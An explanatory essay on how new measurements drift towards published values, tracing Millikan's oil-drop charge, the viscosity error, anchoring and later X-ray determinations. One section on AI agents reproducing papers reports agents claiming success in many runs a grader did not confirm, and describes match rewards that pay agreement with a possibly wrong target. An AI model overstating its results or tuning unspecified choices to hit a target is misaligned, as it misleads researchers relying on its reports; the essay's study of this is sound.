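# How new measurements are drawn towards published values, from Millikan's electron charge to AI reproductions

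## The question and the terms it needs

Scientists measuring a quantity usually know what value others have published for it. That knowledge can pull the new result towards the old one, which helps to keep the old value in use even if it is wrong. The physicist Richard Feynman (1974) gave the best-known account of this in *Cargo Cult Science*, a commencement address at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).

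Robert Millikan had measured the charge of the electron with falling oil drops. Feynman told the graduates that Millikan's value was slightly off because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later measurements, Feynman said, rose from Millikan's value in small steps until they settled at a higher number. He explained that physicists whose result came out well above Millikan's assumed that something was wrong and searched until they found a reason. "When they got a number closer to Millikan's value they didn't look so hard." He thought that physicists of his own day had learnt to avoid this. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) points out that he named no source for the series of values, but the story has become a standard example of confirmation bias in science.

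Feynman attributes the creep in measured values to people looking harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with the published value than when it agrees. That habit is called asymmetric error search here. The creep and the habit need separate evidence, because values can creep for other reasons, and people can check unevenly without producing a visible trend.

Uneven checking can bias a result even if every correction is valid. Most experiments contain several faults, some pushing the result up and others down. A physicist who stops searching once the number looks right leaves in place any remaining faults that push it towards the expected answer. Monwhea Jeng gives a likely case in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*. Nichols and Hull, who made the first quantitative measurement of the pressure of light, reported agreement with Maxwell's theory to within 1 per cent. Bell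 and Green later reworked the data and found a wrong value for the mechanical equivalent of heat, some logarithms taken to the wrong base and several unit errors. Correcting these mistakes widened the gap between measurement and theory to 10 per cent. Jeng supposes that Nichols and Hull would have checked their calculations more carefully if the mistakes had spoiled the agreement, which is plausible but remains a conjecture.

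The same question now arises for AI systems, which can redo published analyses. A developer could train one by rewarding it, in the sense explained below, whenever its number agrees with the published one. If such a system gets a different number, it can keep changing whatever the paper left unspecified until the numbers agree, or it can report that it did not reproduce the published number. The rest of the history and the experiments bear on which of these it will do, and on whether the history of physics helps to predict it. Nobody rewarded the physicists in Feynman's story for agreeing with Millikan, so comparing them with such a system requires some care with terms.

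### Error, uncertainty and the target value

The true value of a quantity is its actual size. *TN 1297* (1994), a guide to measurement uncertainty from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drops the word "true" as redundant, but the word is useful here because many of the published values turned out to be wrong. The target value is the published number, correct or not, to which someone compares a new measurement.

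The error of a result is the result minus the true value. NIST splits it in two by imagining that the same person repeats the same measurement, under the same conditions, an infinite number of times. If *x* is the result, *m* the mean of that endless series and *v* the true value, then

*x* − *v* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *v*).

The first bracket is the random error, which differs from one reading to the next and averages out. The second is the systematic error, which shifts every reading the same way, so repeating the measurement does not reduce it.

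A metal block with a true mass of 100.0 grams is weighed five times on a balance that reads 1.9 grams too high. The readings are 101.9, 102.3, 101.7, 102.1 and 102.0 grams. Their mean is 102.0 grams, so its error is 2.0 grams, of which 1.9 is systematic and 0.1 is random. The standard deviation measures how far the readings scatter. The squares of their distances from the mean add up to 0.20. Dividing this by one less than the number of readings gives 0.05, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, about 0.22 grams. When readings follow the usual bell curve, roughly two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the mean. The mean of five readings scatters less than a single reading by a factor of √5, so its standard deviation is 0.1 grams.

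The stated uncertainty is the margin of error published with a measurement. NIST's *TN 1297* expresses it as an estimated standard deviation. If the person using the balance doesn't know about the fault, they will publish a result of 102.0 ± 0.1 grams, which is twenty stated uncertainties away from the truth. After 500 more weighings, the margin shrinks to 0.01 grams but the 1.9-gram error remains, so the result is about 190 stated uncertainties away.

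A more cautious author might have allowed 1.5 grams for a possible fault in the balance. The usual rule for combining such components, which NIST calls root-sum-of-squares, gives √(0.1² + 1.5²), or about 1.5 grams. An error of 2.0 grams would then be unsurprising. So the stated uncertainty depends heavily on the authors' judgement about faults they have not found.

Once the laboratory has published its result, 102.0 grams is the target value for everyone who weighs the block afterwards. Suppose a later laboratory with a sound balance gets 100.1 ± 0.1 grams. This result has an error of only 0.1 grams, but it is 1.9 grams below the target value, so the staff have good reason to question their own balance.

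### Anchoring

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked people to estimate various percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the person to get a number between 0 and 100. The person said whether the real percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to an estimate. For the African countries, the median estimate was 25 per cent in the group given 10 and 45 per cent in the group given 65.

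A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so its number should get no weight and the entire 20-point gap between the groups is unjustified. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people start from the number at hand and adjust too little. They found the same effect when people produced the starting point themselves. High-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw the product written from 8 down to 1, and 512 among those who saw it written from 1 up to 8. The correct answer is 40,320.

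Tversky and Kahneman also attributed overconfidence at least partly to this habit. In most of the studies they reviewed, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but the true value fell outside them about 30% of the time. A stated uncertainty that rests on judgement can be too narrow in the same way.

It is less clear how much of this applies in a physics laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman held that experienced researchers fall into the same biases when they think intuitively, but their subjects were guessing, whereas a physicist has readings and months to think about them. The larger difference is that Millikan's value, unlike the number on the wheel, was evidence, so it was proper for it to have some influence on later estimates. For measurements, anchoring therefore means the pull of a known earlier value on a new estimate *beyond what the evidence for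 the earlier value justifies*. Anchoring is hard to demonstrate outside the psychologist's laboratory because one has to show that the pull was stronger than the evidence justified.

### Other reasons for results to agree

A bandwagon effect is a pattern in which successive published measurements agree with one another better than with the value accepted later. Jeng takes the name from the work of Allan Franklin. The name doesn't imply a particular cause, since anchoring and at least three other things can each produce the pattern.

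One is the reasonable use of earlier evidence. The standard way to combine two independent measurements is to weight each by one over the square of its uncertainty. If the faulty balance's 102.0 grams came with a realistic margin of 1.5 grams, combining it with the later 100.1 ± 0.1 grams gives 100.11 grams, so the old value hardly affects the estimate. If the old value came with a margin of 0.1 grams, the rule gives the midpoint, 101.05 grams, though with a gap that wide, a careful person would doubt one of the margins before averaging. Someone who followed the rule anyway would be just over a gram out because they trusted a paper that understated its uncertainty, which a psychologist would not call anchoring.

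People can also give too little weight to what they knew before. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in an earlier report version of *Judgment under Uncertainty*, told some subjects that a group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. The subjects then read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. For the same sketch, the odds should have differed by a factor of more than five between the two mixtures, but the answers were essentially the same, because the subjects went by the sketch and ignored the mixture. So we cannot assume, without looking at the case, that a scientist gives earlier evidence too much weight.

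Even when it is justified to weight a result towards an earlier value, this should be done after the measurement. If each laboratory combines its result with the old value before publishing, anyone who later averages the results counts the old value many times. The Particle Data Group, which compiles and averages measurements of particle properties, was aware that its own tables could draw new results towards old values. Jeng quotes its 1980 warning of "a psychological danger in preparing tables of 'right' answers", and its reminder that a result can lie five standard deviations from the average of all earlier ones and still be right.

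Shared inputs are another cause. Many results depend on quantities that the experimenters did not measure themselves, and NIST notes that errors in those quantities contribute to the error of the result. Feynman himself attributed Millikan's error to an incorrect value for the viscosity of air. If five laboratories take the same wrong viscosity from the same handbook, their values for the electron charge will all be wrong in the same direction and will agree with each other, even if no laboratory has seen another's result. A random error in the original viscosity measurement becomes a systematic error for everyone who uses the figure, which NIST mentions as a reason to be careful with the terms "random" and "systematic".

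Selective publication happens after the measurements are made. Suppose that ten laboratories measure without any bias, but those whose results lie far from the accepted value don't submit them, or cannot get them past a referee. The published results will cluster around the accepted value even though no measurement was biased towards it. Feynman attacked this in the same address, in a passage on cigarette advertising, where "publication probability depends upon the answer". He treated it as a separate fault from the one in the Millikan story. In practice the two overlap, since a physicist who throws out a run because it looks wrong is also selecting results, but within one experiment.

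### Agents, reproductions and match rewards

An agent here is an AI system that plans, writes and runs code over many steps to complete a task. A reproduction repeats a published analysis or experiment to see whether it gives the reported numbers again. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce results from 100 machine-learning papers. For each paper, they fixed one number and a tolerance in advance and told the agent the number. For example, one paper reports a method for adapting an image classifier, and the agent had to run its own experiment and reach the method's reported test accuracy of 79.42 per cent, within the tolerance.

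A reproduction differs from a measurement in what counts as the right answer. The electron's charge doesn't depend on what anyone has published about it. In a reproduction, the right answer is the number the described method gives when someone applies it faithfully to the described data. That number may differ from the target value if the original authors made a mistake, reported only the best of many runs, or left out a step that mattered.

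How close a result must be to the published value to count as reproduced is a convention. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) counts a numerical claim as reproduced if the relative error is at most 5 per cent, and as close if the error is above 5 but at most 10 per cent. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), the agent writes down a tolerance for each number before it judges its own output, and may accept only results within that tolerance.

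Showing an agent the published number is useful because the agent can check its work against it. The most common working error Salunkhe and colleagues found, in 63 of 400 runs, was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. They tested four models, leaving out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost. The agents claimed success in 128 runs, while a separate model that graded the logs and outputs confirmed success in 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed.

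Those agents were taking a test, and nothing they did changed the models afterwards. In reinforcement learning the score does change the model: the system attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of behaviour more frequent. "Paying" an agent means no more than this. A match reward is a training signal of this kind, paid when the agent's result falls within a set tolerance of the target value. In its simplest form, with *x* for the agent's result, *t* for the target value and τ for the tolerance,

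reward = 1 if |*x* − *t*| ≤ τ|*t*|, and 0 otherwise.

The formula does not include the true value. If the target is the faulty balance's reading for the block and the tolerance is 1 per cent, an agent that reports 102.0 grams earns the full reward, while one that reports the much more accurate figure of 100.1 grams earns nothing. If the tolerance is 5 per cent, both earn the full reward.

Developers already use reproduction as a training task, though with a more elaborate reward. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to recreate figures from machine-learning papers. They blanked out the original figure in the agent's copy of the paper and showed it only to the model that did the scoring. That model averaged five scores, which covered likeness to the original figure, the scientific claim, the faithfulness of the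 experiment, the use of computing time and the agent's honesty. They did not score likeness alone because they did not consider a perfect copy of the plot the same as a successful replication.

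## Millikan's 1913 value and the source of its error

Millikan began to measure the electron's charge in 1907, at the University of Chicago, by timing the fall of clouds of charged water droplets. The droplets in a cloud differ in size and charge, so they fall at different speeds. This led him to follow single drops, and then to replace water, which evaporates, with oil (Du Bridge and Epstein, 1959, *Robert Andrews Millikan*). Millikan remembered thinking of oil alone on a train, but his student Harvey Fletcher remembered suggesting it. Perry (2007), in *Remembering the oil-drop experiment*, compares their memoirs without settling whose idea it was. The value in Feynman's story comes from the finished experiment, which Millikan (1913) reported in *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant* with enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculation.

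### From two speeds to a charge

An atomiser blew a mist of clock oil into a chamber, and drops fell through a pinhole into the space between two horizontal plates 16 millimetres apart. Millikan picked out one drop through a telescope and timed its fall over about a centimetre. Then he put about 5,000 volts across the plates to pull the charged drop back up, and timed its rise. He could repeat this with the same drop for most of an hour. From time to time the drop caught an ion from the air, which changed its upward speed. Millikan used X-rays to make this happen more often.

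A drop this small reaches a steady speed almost at once, because the drag of the air balances the force on it. Stokes's law gives the drag on a sphere of radius *a* moving at speed *v* through air of viscosity η as 6πη*av*. Let *W* be the drop's weight, less the buoyancy of the air, *v*₁ its speed of fall, *v*₂ its speed of rise, *F* the strength of the electric field and *q* the charge on the drop. Then

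falling: *W* = 6πη*av*₁

rising: *Fq* = *W* + 6πη*av*₂ = 6πη*a*(*v*₁ + *v*₂).

The radius, a few thousandths of a millimetre, was too small to measure directly, but the fall supplies it. The weight is also (4/3)π*a*³(σ − ρ)*g*, where σ and ρ are the densities of oil and air and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Setting the two expressions for *W* equal gives *a* = √(9η*v*₁ / 2*g*(σ − ρ)), and so

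*q* = (6πη/*F*) (*v*₁ + *v*₂) √(9η*v*₁ / 2*g*(σ − ρ)).

The viscosity of air, η, enters the calculation twice, once in the drag and once under the square root, so the charge varies as η × √η, or η^(3/2). If the viscosity figure is 0.4 per cent too low, the calculated charge is 0.6 per cent too low (0.996^(3/2) = 0.994). This error is systematic, so timing more drops does not reduce it.

The formula gives the total charge on a drop, which may be the charge of one electron or of a hundred. To find the charge of one electron, Millikan used changes in a drop's charge. His drop number 6 rose through the timed distance in 80.7 seconds at first and then, as it gained and lost ions, in 22.4, 140.6, 79.6 and 34.8 seconds. Its speed of fall stayed the same, so each change in charge is proportional to the change in upward speed. With the timed distance as the unit of length, the four changes in speed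 were 0.03234, 0.03751, 0.00535 and 0.01616 per second. Dividing them by 6, 7, 1 and 3 gives 0.00539, 0.00536, 0.00535 and 0.00539.

Once Millikan had the unit from these small whole numbers, he could count the units in the total charge, which had gone from 18 to 24, 17, 18 and 21. Pearson (2005) points out that finding a common factor in the total charges would have been much harder. Few people could see that 60.85, 41.28 and 69.52 are all multiples of 2.173.

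### The correction for small drops

For drop 6, the formula gives an electron charge of 4.991 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units (esu), the units Millikan used. A smaller drop in thinner air gave 7.210 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu. The electron's charge cannot depend on the size of the drop, so something was wrong with Stokes's law.

The law treats air as a continuous fluid. Air consists of molecules, and when a drop is not much larger than the distance *l* that a molecule travels between collisions, the air slips past it and the drag is weaker. The drop falls faster than Stokes's law predicts, so the formula gives too large a radius and too large a charge. Millikan multiplied the predicted speed of fall by (1 + *Al*/*a*), with *A* a constant to be found by experiment. If *e*₁ is the uncorrected unit and *e* the true one, this leads to

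*e*₁^(2/3) = *e*^(2/3) (1 + *Al*/*a*).

A graph of *e*₁^(2/3) against *l*/*a* should therefore be a straight line that meets the vertical axis at *e*^(2/3), where the drop is so large that the slip no longer matters. Millikan varied *l*/*a* nearly thirtyfold, mostly by pumping air out of the chamber. The points lay on a line, and its slope gave *A* = 0.874. For drop 6, *l*/*a* was 0.034, so the correction factor is (1 + 0.874 × 0.034)^(3/2), or 1.045. Dividing by it lowers the unit from 4.991 to about 4.78 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu.

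To work out the radii for the graph, Millikan assumed a value for the electron's charge, 4.78 × 10⁻¹⁰. Although this is very close to the answer he published, the assumption did not determine the result. He remarked that an assumed value 5 or 6 per cent out would have made no appreciable difference, and he was right, because a different assumption changes every radius by the same factor. This changes the slope of the line but not the point where it meets the axis.

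### The value and its margin

Millikan took his final value from 23 drops observed at atmospheric pressure, where the correction was small. It was (4.774 ± 0.009) × 10⁻¹⁰ esu, which SciPython lists as (1.592 ± 0.003) × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The SI now fixes the charge at exactly 1.602176634 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, or 4.803 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu. Millikan's value was therefore 0.6 per cent too low, an error more than three times his stated uncertainty.

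A miss of that size is worse than it would be for a modern result, because Millikan gave his ± 0.009 as an estimated limit, not a standard deviation. He judged that the viscosity of air, the distance between the plates, the voltage, and the distance over which he timed the drops could each introduce an error of at most 0.1 per cent in the charge. Combining the four by root-sum-square gave 0.2 per cent. This figure did not include the scatter of the drops, which on its own would have given a "probable error", the margin within which the truth lies with even odds, of 1 part in 3,000. Millikan warned readers not to take that smaller number for the accuracy of the result.

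Millikan's assistant J. Yinbong Lee repeated the measurement on 14 drops and got a value within 1 part in 6,000 of Millikan's. But Lee used the same apparatus and correction constant as Millikan, so the agreement is evidence only of careful timing.

### Where the viscosity came from

Millikan wrote that the viscosity of air introduced as much uncertainty as anything else in the method, and he had Lachlan Gilchrist and I. M. Rapp each make a new determination of it. He averaged their results with three older ones, using what he considered the best result from each of five different methods. The values below are for air at 23 °C, in units of 10⁻⁷ poise.

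| Observer | Year | Method | Viscosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomlinson | 1886 | Damping of a pendulum | 1,825.8 |
| Hogg | 1905 | Damping of oscillating cylinders | 1,822.7 |
| Grindley and Gibson | 1908 | Flow through a large pipe | 1,823.2 |
| Gilchrist | 1913 | Concentric cylinders | 1,825.7 |
| Rapp | 1913 | Flow through a capillary tube | 1,822.7 |
| Mean used by Millikan | | | 1,824.0 |

No value in the table differs from the mean by more than about 1 part in 1,000, and Millikan concluded that the viscosity of air was known to that accuracy. With everything else unchanged, his charge would match the modern value if the viscosity were about 1,831, or 0.4 per cent higher than the figure he used. The 1930s measurements that Du Bridge and Epstein list ran from 1,829 to 1,835. The viscosity can therefore explain the whole error in his charge, though the other three quantities may have contributed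 a little. The American Physical Society's *August, 1913* also names the viscosity as the probable cause, as Feynman did.

Du Bridge and Epstein blame the error on E. L. Harrington's value for the viscosity of air. Harrington's work dates from 1916, so it can have affected only Millikan's 1917 determination. The 1913 error came from the mean of five viscosity measurements.

The five viscosities show the pattern of a bandwagon effect. They lie within 0.2 per cent of one another, and all are at least 0.3 per cent below the value implied by the modern charge. Gilchrist and Rapp, who produced the two newest values, cannot have matched them to each other, because they finished their calculations at different institutions and neither knew the other's result. Both could have known the older values, but Millikan's paper contains no evidence that those values influenced them.

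Millikan's choice of which viscosity values to average also affected his result. He left out the work of several observers in Leipzig and Halle, who had found values about 1.3 per cent above his mean. He explained in a footnote that they had not been trying for an absolute value, that several of them had used the same tube, and that the tubes were so narrow that a small error in the bore would have a large effect, since the calculation uses its fourth power. These were good reasons, and the German figure was further from the truth than his. Even so, including it as a sixth value would have raised the mean to 1,828 and the charge to 4.79 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu, removing about half the error through the luck of one mistake partly cancelling another.

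### The discarded drops

The better-known complaint against the 1913 paper concerns drops that Millikan measured but did not print. It grew out of his quarrel with Felix Ehrenhaft of the University of Vienna, who had measured the charges on small metal particles and reported some well below Millikan's unit. If Ehrenhaft's "sub-electrons" existed, there was no smallest charge of the kind Millikan claimed. The consistency of Millikan's drops was therefore part of his argument, and he stressed it. He wrote that only one of the 58 drops in his table lay as much as 0.5 per cent off the line, and that the table "represents all of the drops experimented upon during 60 consecutive days".

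The notebooks contradict this, because they hold data on many more drops from February to April 1912 than the 58 he published. Caltech, which has put them online in facsimile, describes them as the only two laboratory notebooks that Millikan kept among his papers. Nobody in the later dispute denies that he left drops out, but they disagree about why.

In *Subelectrons, Presuppositions, and the Millikan-Ehrenhaft Dispute*, the historian Gerald Holton (1978) linked Millikan's notebooks to his dispute with Ehrenhaft. Holton argued that Millikan was convinced from the start that charge comes in whole units, and so believed that something had gone wrong in any run that didn't fit. Ehrenhaft had no such conviction and took similar readings as evidence of smaller charges. On this account, Millikan's selection of runs depended on the assumption he was trying to prove, although it turned out to be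 correct.

Physics' *Landmarks—Millikan Measures the Electron's Charge* reports that David Goodstein, a physicist at Caltech, went through the notes and concluded that Millikan had excluded drops because the observations on them were incomplete, regardless of the charge they implied. One sentence in the 1913 paper supports this by describing the 58 drops as those on which Millikan had made "complete series of observations". But the sentence about 60 consecutive days has no such qualification, so it is false as printed even if every exclusion was proper.

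Jeng gives three reasons for the exclusions. Millikan excluded some drops because the equipment was plainly not working, others because the data failed consistency checks, and a few more simply because the calculated charge was too far from the value he believed correct. The third reason directly contradicts Goodstein's account. Jeng also notes that Millikan had often already calculated the charge when he discarded a drop. He therefore knew the result when he made the decision, though this does not prove that it was his reason. It is likely, though disputed, that he excluded a few drops because their charges did not match the value he expected.

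Millikan's exclusion of some drops did not cause the error in his value for the charge. The physicist and historian Allan Franklin found that the selection left the value unchanged and affected only its statistical error. The published figures support this. The 23 drops Millikan chose and all 58 he published give charges that differ by about 0.04 per cent. If he had hidden another 58 drops, they would have had to average 1.2 per cent higher than the published ones to raise the overall average to the modern value. There is no reason to expect that, since he would have used the same viscosity for them.

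The exclusions also did not narrow the stated uncertainty, which Millikan had calculated from the four instrumental quantities. But they made the drops look more consistent than they were, which helped him in his dispute with Ehrenhaft. Franklin's calculation doesn't excuse that. Millikan printed no comparison of the results with and without the excluded drops, so readers could not judge whether the selection was harmless.

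Millikan's new value was 2.4 per cent lower than his earlier oil-drop value of 4.891 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu, so whatever he expected in 1912, he was not holding on to his own published number. He traced most of the change to the old telescope, whose depth of focus was so great that a drop could drift towards or away from him without his noticing. A drift of 5 millimetres caused a 1 per cent error in the charge. Other laboratories offered no precise figure to aim at either. Values from Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles struck by molecules, ran from 4.24 to 5.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu, and Millikan put the accuracy of the best rival methods at about 3 per cent.

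## Measurements of the electron charge from 1917 to 1951

Anyone who measured the electron's charge after 1913 could compare the result with Millikan's precise but slightly low figure. The later values are in print, so it is easy to check whether they rose gradually, as Feynman described. His explanation, that experimenters looked more carefully for errors when their results were further from Millikan's, is much harder to test because published values don't show how thoroughly they were checked.

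### The published values

SciPython lists 17 values from publications between 1913 and 1951. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024), a statistics paper that reanalyses Millikan's drops, quotes Feynman and cites this list. It names three measurements that followed Millikan's, by A. P. R. Wadlund in 1928, Erik Bäcklin in 1929 and J. A. Bearden in 1931. In units of 10⁻²¹ coulombs, Millikan's value was 159.2 and the later three were 159.24, 159.88 and 160.31. The modern value is 160.22, so this looks like the gradual rise Feynman described, except that the last value is slightly too high.

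The first small rise in a plot of SciPython's values in coulombs comes from rounding. Wadlund published 4.774 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu, the same value as Millikan, and both convert to 159.24 × 10⁻²¹ coulombs. SciPython rounds Millikan's value to 159.2 but not Wadlund's, so the plot shows a difference that isn't in the original papers.

The list has other errors. It gives one of Raymond Birge's recommended values twice, under 1936 and 1937. It dates Sten von Friesen's value to 1937, when H. R. Robinson reported it in a review, but the value goes back to von Friesen's thesis at Uppsala, *Precision measurements of electron wave spectra* (von Friesen, 1935). It also omits the value that Millikan (1930) recommended in *The most probable 1930 values of the electron and related constants* after reviewing his own work.

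Sources give different margins of error for Millikan's 1917 value. SciPython's figure converts to about 0.010 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu, while NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts* gives 0.002 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu. Millikan gave 0.005 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu in 1930, when he said the 1917 value needed only small corrections for units.

The repaired list below is in units of 10⁻¹⁰ esu, with SciPython's margins converted from coulombs. The last column gives the difference from the modern value, 4.8032. An "evaluation" is a value that somebody recommended after weighing existing measurements.

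| Year | Authors | Method | Value | Stated uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drop | 4.774 | 0.002 to 0.010 | −0.029 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-ray | 4.774 | 0.007 | −0.029 |
| 1929 | Birge | Evaluation | 4.770 | 0.005 | −0.033 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 4.793 | 0.014 | −0.010 |
| 1930 | Millikan | Oil drop, 1917 result corrected | 4.770 | 0.005 | −0.033 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-ray | 4.806 | 0.003 | +0.003 |
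| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-ray | 4.805 | 0.002 | +0.002 |
| 1935 | Söderman | X-ray | 4.806 | 0.003 | +0.003 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-ray | 4.8036 | 0.0005 | +0.0004 |
| 1935 | von Friesen | Electron diffraction | 4.796 | 0.005 | −0.007 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drop, new viscosity | 4.818 | 0.011 | +0.015 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drop | 4.752 | 0.008 | −0.051 |
| 1936 | Birge | Evaluation | 4.8029 | 0.0005 | −0.0003 |
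| 1937 | Robinson | Evaluation | 4.803 | 0.001 | −0.0002 |
| 1939 | Dunnington | Evaluation | 4.8025 | 0.0004 | −0.0007 |
| 1951 | DuMond and Cohen | Evaluation | 4.80223 | 0.00007 | −0.0010 |

Many of the table's rows are not new measurements. SciPython's data file labels Birge's 1936 value and Dunnington's 1939 value "X-Ray", but Dunnington called his paper a revaluation and Birge was also assessing other people's results. Excluding the evaluations and Millikan's correction of his own value, only nine entries after 1917 include any new experimental work, all from 1928 to 1936.

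At least two oil-drop papers are still missing from SciPython's list. One is *The Electronic Charge* (1940), in which Laby and Hopper announced that they had finished measuring the charge with a new version of the method. A second, which they cite, is a 1937 paper from Tokyo by Ishida and two colleagues.

No published values of the electron charge appear between 1917 and 1928. Holton, in the APS account of the experiment, attributes this gap to Millikan's precision, which other experiments did not improve on for a decade. If so, there are no values from the years when Millikan's number had no serious rival to test for a pull towards it.

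### A charge measured without air

Wadlund, Bäcklin, Bearden and Söderman all calculated *e* by dividing the Faraday constant, *F*, by the Avogadro constant, *N*, a method that involves no drops or air. *F* is the charge needed to deposit one mole of an element such as silver, whose atoms each carry one unit of charge in solution. A mole contains *N* atoms, so *F* = *Ne*. Physicists could measure *F* by electrolysis, passing a known current through a solution for a known time and weighing the silver deposited. They got *N* by counting the atoms in a crystal.

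In rock salt, sodium and chlorine atoms alternate at the corners of small cubes with sides of length *d*. There is one such cube for each atom, so a pair of atoms takes up a volume of 2*d*³. If *M* is the mass of a mole of salt and σ its density, a mole takes up *M*/σ, and so

*N* = *M* / (2σ*d*³) and *e* = *F*/*N* = 2σ*d*³*F* / *M*.

Physicists measure the spacing *d* with X-rays. A crystal strongly reflects X-rays of wavelength λ only at angles θ to its surface that satisfy Bragg's equation, *n*λ = 2*d* sin θ, where *n* is a whole number. If they know the wavelength, they can measure the angle and calculate the spacing.

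At first, physicists had to run this calculation backwards. Moseley, who measured the X-ray spectra of the elements, calculated a spacing of 2.814 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres for rock salt from its density, its molecular weight and an *N* of 6.05 × 10²³. He then used crystal spacings to work out his wavelengths. But his value of *N* came from an assumed electron charge. (The passage gives this as 4.89 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu, though his *N* corresponds to about 4.78.) Calculating the electron's charge from wavelengths found in this way would therefore only reproduce the assumed value.

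A ruled grating gets round this problem. It is a flat surface with fine parallel lines cut into it at a spacing *D*, wide enough to measure against an ordinary standard of length. The experimenter sends X-rays across it at a very shallow angle α. Waves from neighbouring lines reinforce one another at the angles β for which

*n*λ = *D*(cos α − cos β).

This gives the wavelength from one length and two angles, with no assumption about the electron. The experimenter can then reflect the same X-rays from a crystal to find *d*, and calculate the charge from *d*.

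The grating wavelengths were longer than the crystal wavelengths. Miller (1940), who used the grating wavelengths to study quartz, reports that Bearden, Bäcklin and Söderman had independently found the true wavelengths to be 1.00203 times those on the conventional scale. The crystal spacing increases by the same factor, and the charge depends on the cube of the spacing, so the charge increases by a factor of 1.00203³, or 1.0061. With Moseley's density and molecular weight and the modern Faraday constant, the old spacing gives a charge of 4.778 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu and the corrected spacing gives 4.808 × 10⁻¹⁰ esu. The X-ray value was therefore higher than Millikan's by about as much as his was too low.

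An error in the viscosity of air cannot affect this result, because the calculation does not use viscosity. However, an error of 0.1 per cent in the wavelength becomes an error of 0.3 per cent in the charge, twice the effect of the same percentage error in viscosity in an oil-drop experiment. The method also assumes that the spacing in the parts of the crystal that reflect X-rays equals the average spacing throughout the crystal, which is the spacing that corresponds to the density. This assumption was open to doubt in the early 1930s.

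### Two values in 1935

Robinson (1935), in *The charge of the electron*, recalled that in 1929 physicists generally accepted Millikan's value as accurate to 1 part in 1,000, and that the charge seemed very likely to lie between 4.768 and 4.772. The modern value is 0.031 above the top of that range, which is only 0.004 wide.

The range is centred on 4.770, the value that both Birge and Millikan recommended. Two small corrections had lowered it from 4.774. One was for a change in the accepted speed of light, which fixes the number of volts in an electrostatic unit, and the other was for a slight mismatch between practical and absolute electrical units. Robinson saw physicists' belief that such small corrections were worth making as a sign of Millikan's authority. They had good reason to make the corrections, but these moved the value further from the truth because it still contained an error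 about seven times their size.

By 1935, Robinson continued, there were two values of the charge that differed by more than 7 parts in 1,000: Millikan's, and one derived from X-ray wavelengths by a method that physicists had only begun to use fully in 1929. DavePhD, a contributor to the website Skeptics Stack Exchange, quotes Robinson at length and cites this passage to reject Feynman's account. He says that a different technique had contradicted Millikan by 1929, and that by 1935 physicists had realised that the value used for the viscosity was wrong.

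The process was slower than that suggests. In his Caltech doctoral thesis, *A Precision Comparison of Laue and Bragg Reflection*, Vinton Brown (1935) treated the question as open. He gave the X-ray charge as 4.8055, the oil-drop charge as 4.768, and Birge's composite value as 4.7668. He wrote that the disagreement between grating and crystal wavelengths had caused "considerable disquietude in the minds of physicists". Several observers with different apparatus had found the same disagreement, so he did not think experimental error could explain it.

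Brown was testing whether the crystals caused the discrepancy between the X-ray value and Millikan's. Fritz Zwicky had proposed that a crystal of rock salt consists of perfect blocks separated by planes about 10 per cent denser than the blocks. The blocks reflect the X-rays, so the spacing measured with X-rays would be larger than the spacing calculated from the density of the whole crystal. Zwicky predicted a difference of 0.3 per cent. Because the charge depends on the cube of the spacing, it would differ by 0.9 per cent, more than enough to account for the X-ray value without any error in Millikan's.

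To look for such an effect, Brown compared reflections from the surface of a calcite crystal with reflections from planes inside it. A difference of 0.3 per cent between the two spacings would have changed the angle between two lines in the X-ray spectrum of molybdenum by about 4 seconds of arc, out of some 2,630. The experiment was demanding to set up, and Brown did it to find out whether the X-ray result rested on a false assumption.

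Brown's work could be an example of asymmetric error search, since he was looking for a mistake in the result that disagreed with Millikan's. But he also mentioned evidence for the higher charge. Arthur Ruark had shown that, with that charge, the energies of electrons knocked out of atoms by X-rays matched the X-ray wavelengths. Brown called such evidence inconclusive but said that it needed an explanation. The fault might lie in either of two places, and other physicists were examining the one Brown was not.

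### New measurements of the viscosity

Feynman asked why nobody found the higher number right away. The shared viscosity figure explains much of the delay, since a careful physicist who repeated Millikan's work using the same figure should have got Millikan's answer. Physicists discovered the error only when they used an independent method, and they traced it to the viscosity figure by measuring the viscosity again.

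Millikan's 1913 charge rises to 4.794 with the lowest of the 1930s viscosities that Du Bridge and Epstein list (1,829 × 10⁻⁷ poise) and to 4.817 with the highest (1,835 × 10⁻⁷ poise). The X-ray values of 1931 and 1935, between 4.8036 and 4.806, fall near the middle of that range, so they no longer conflict with Millikan's result.

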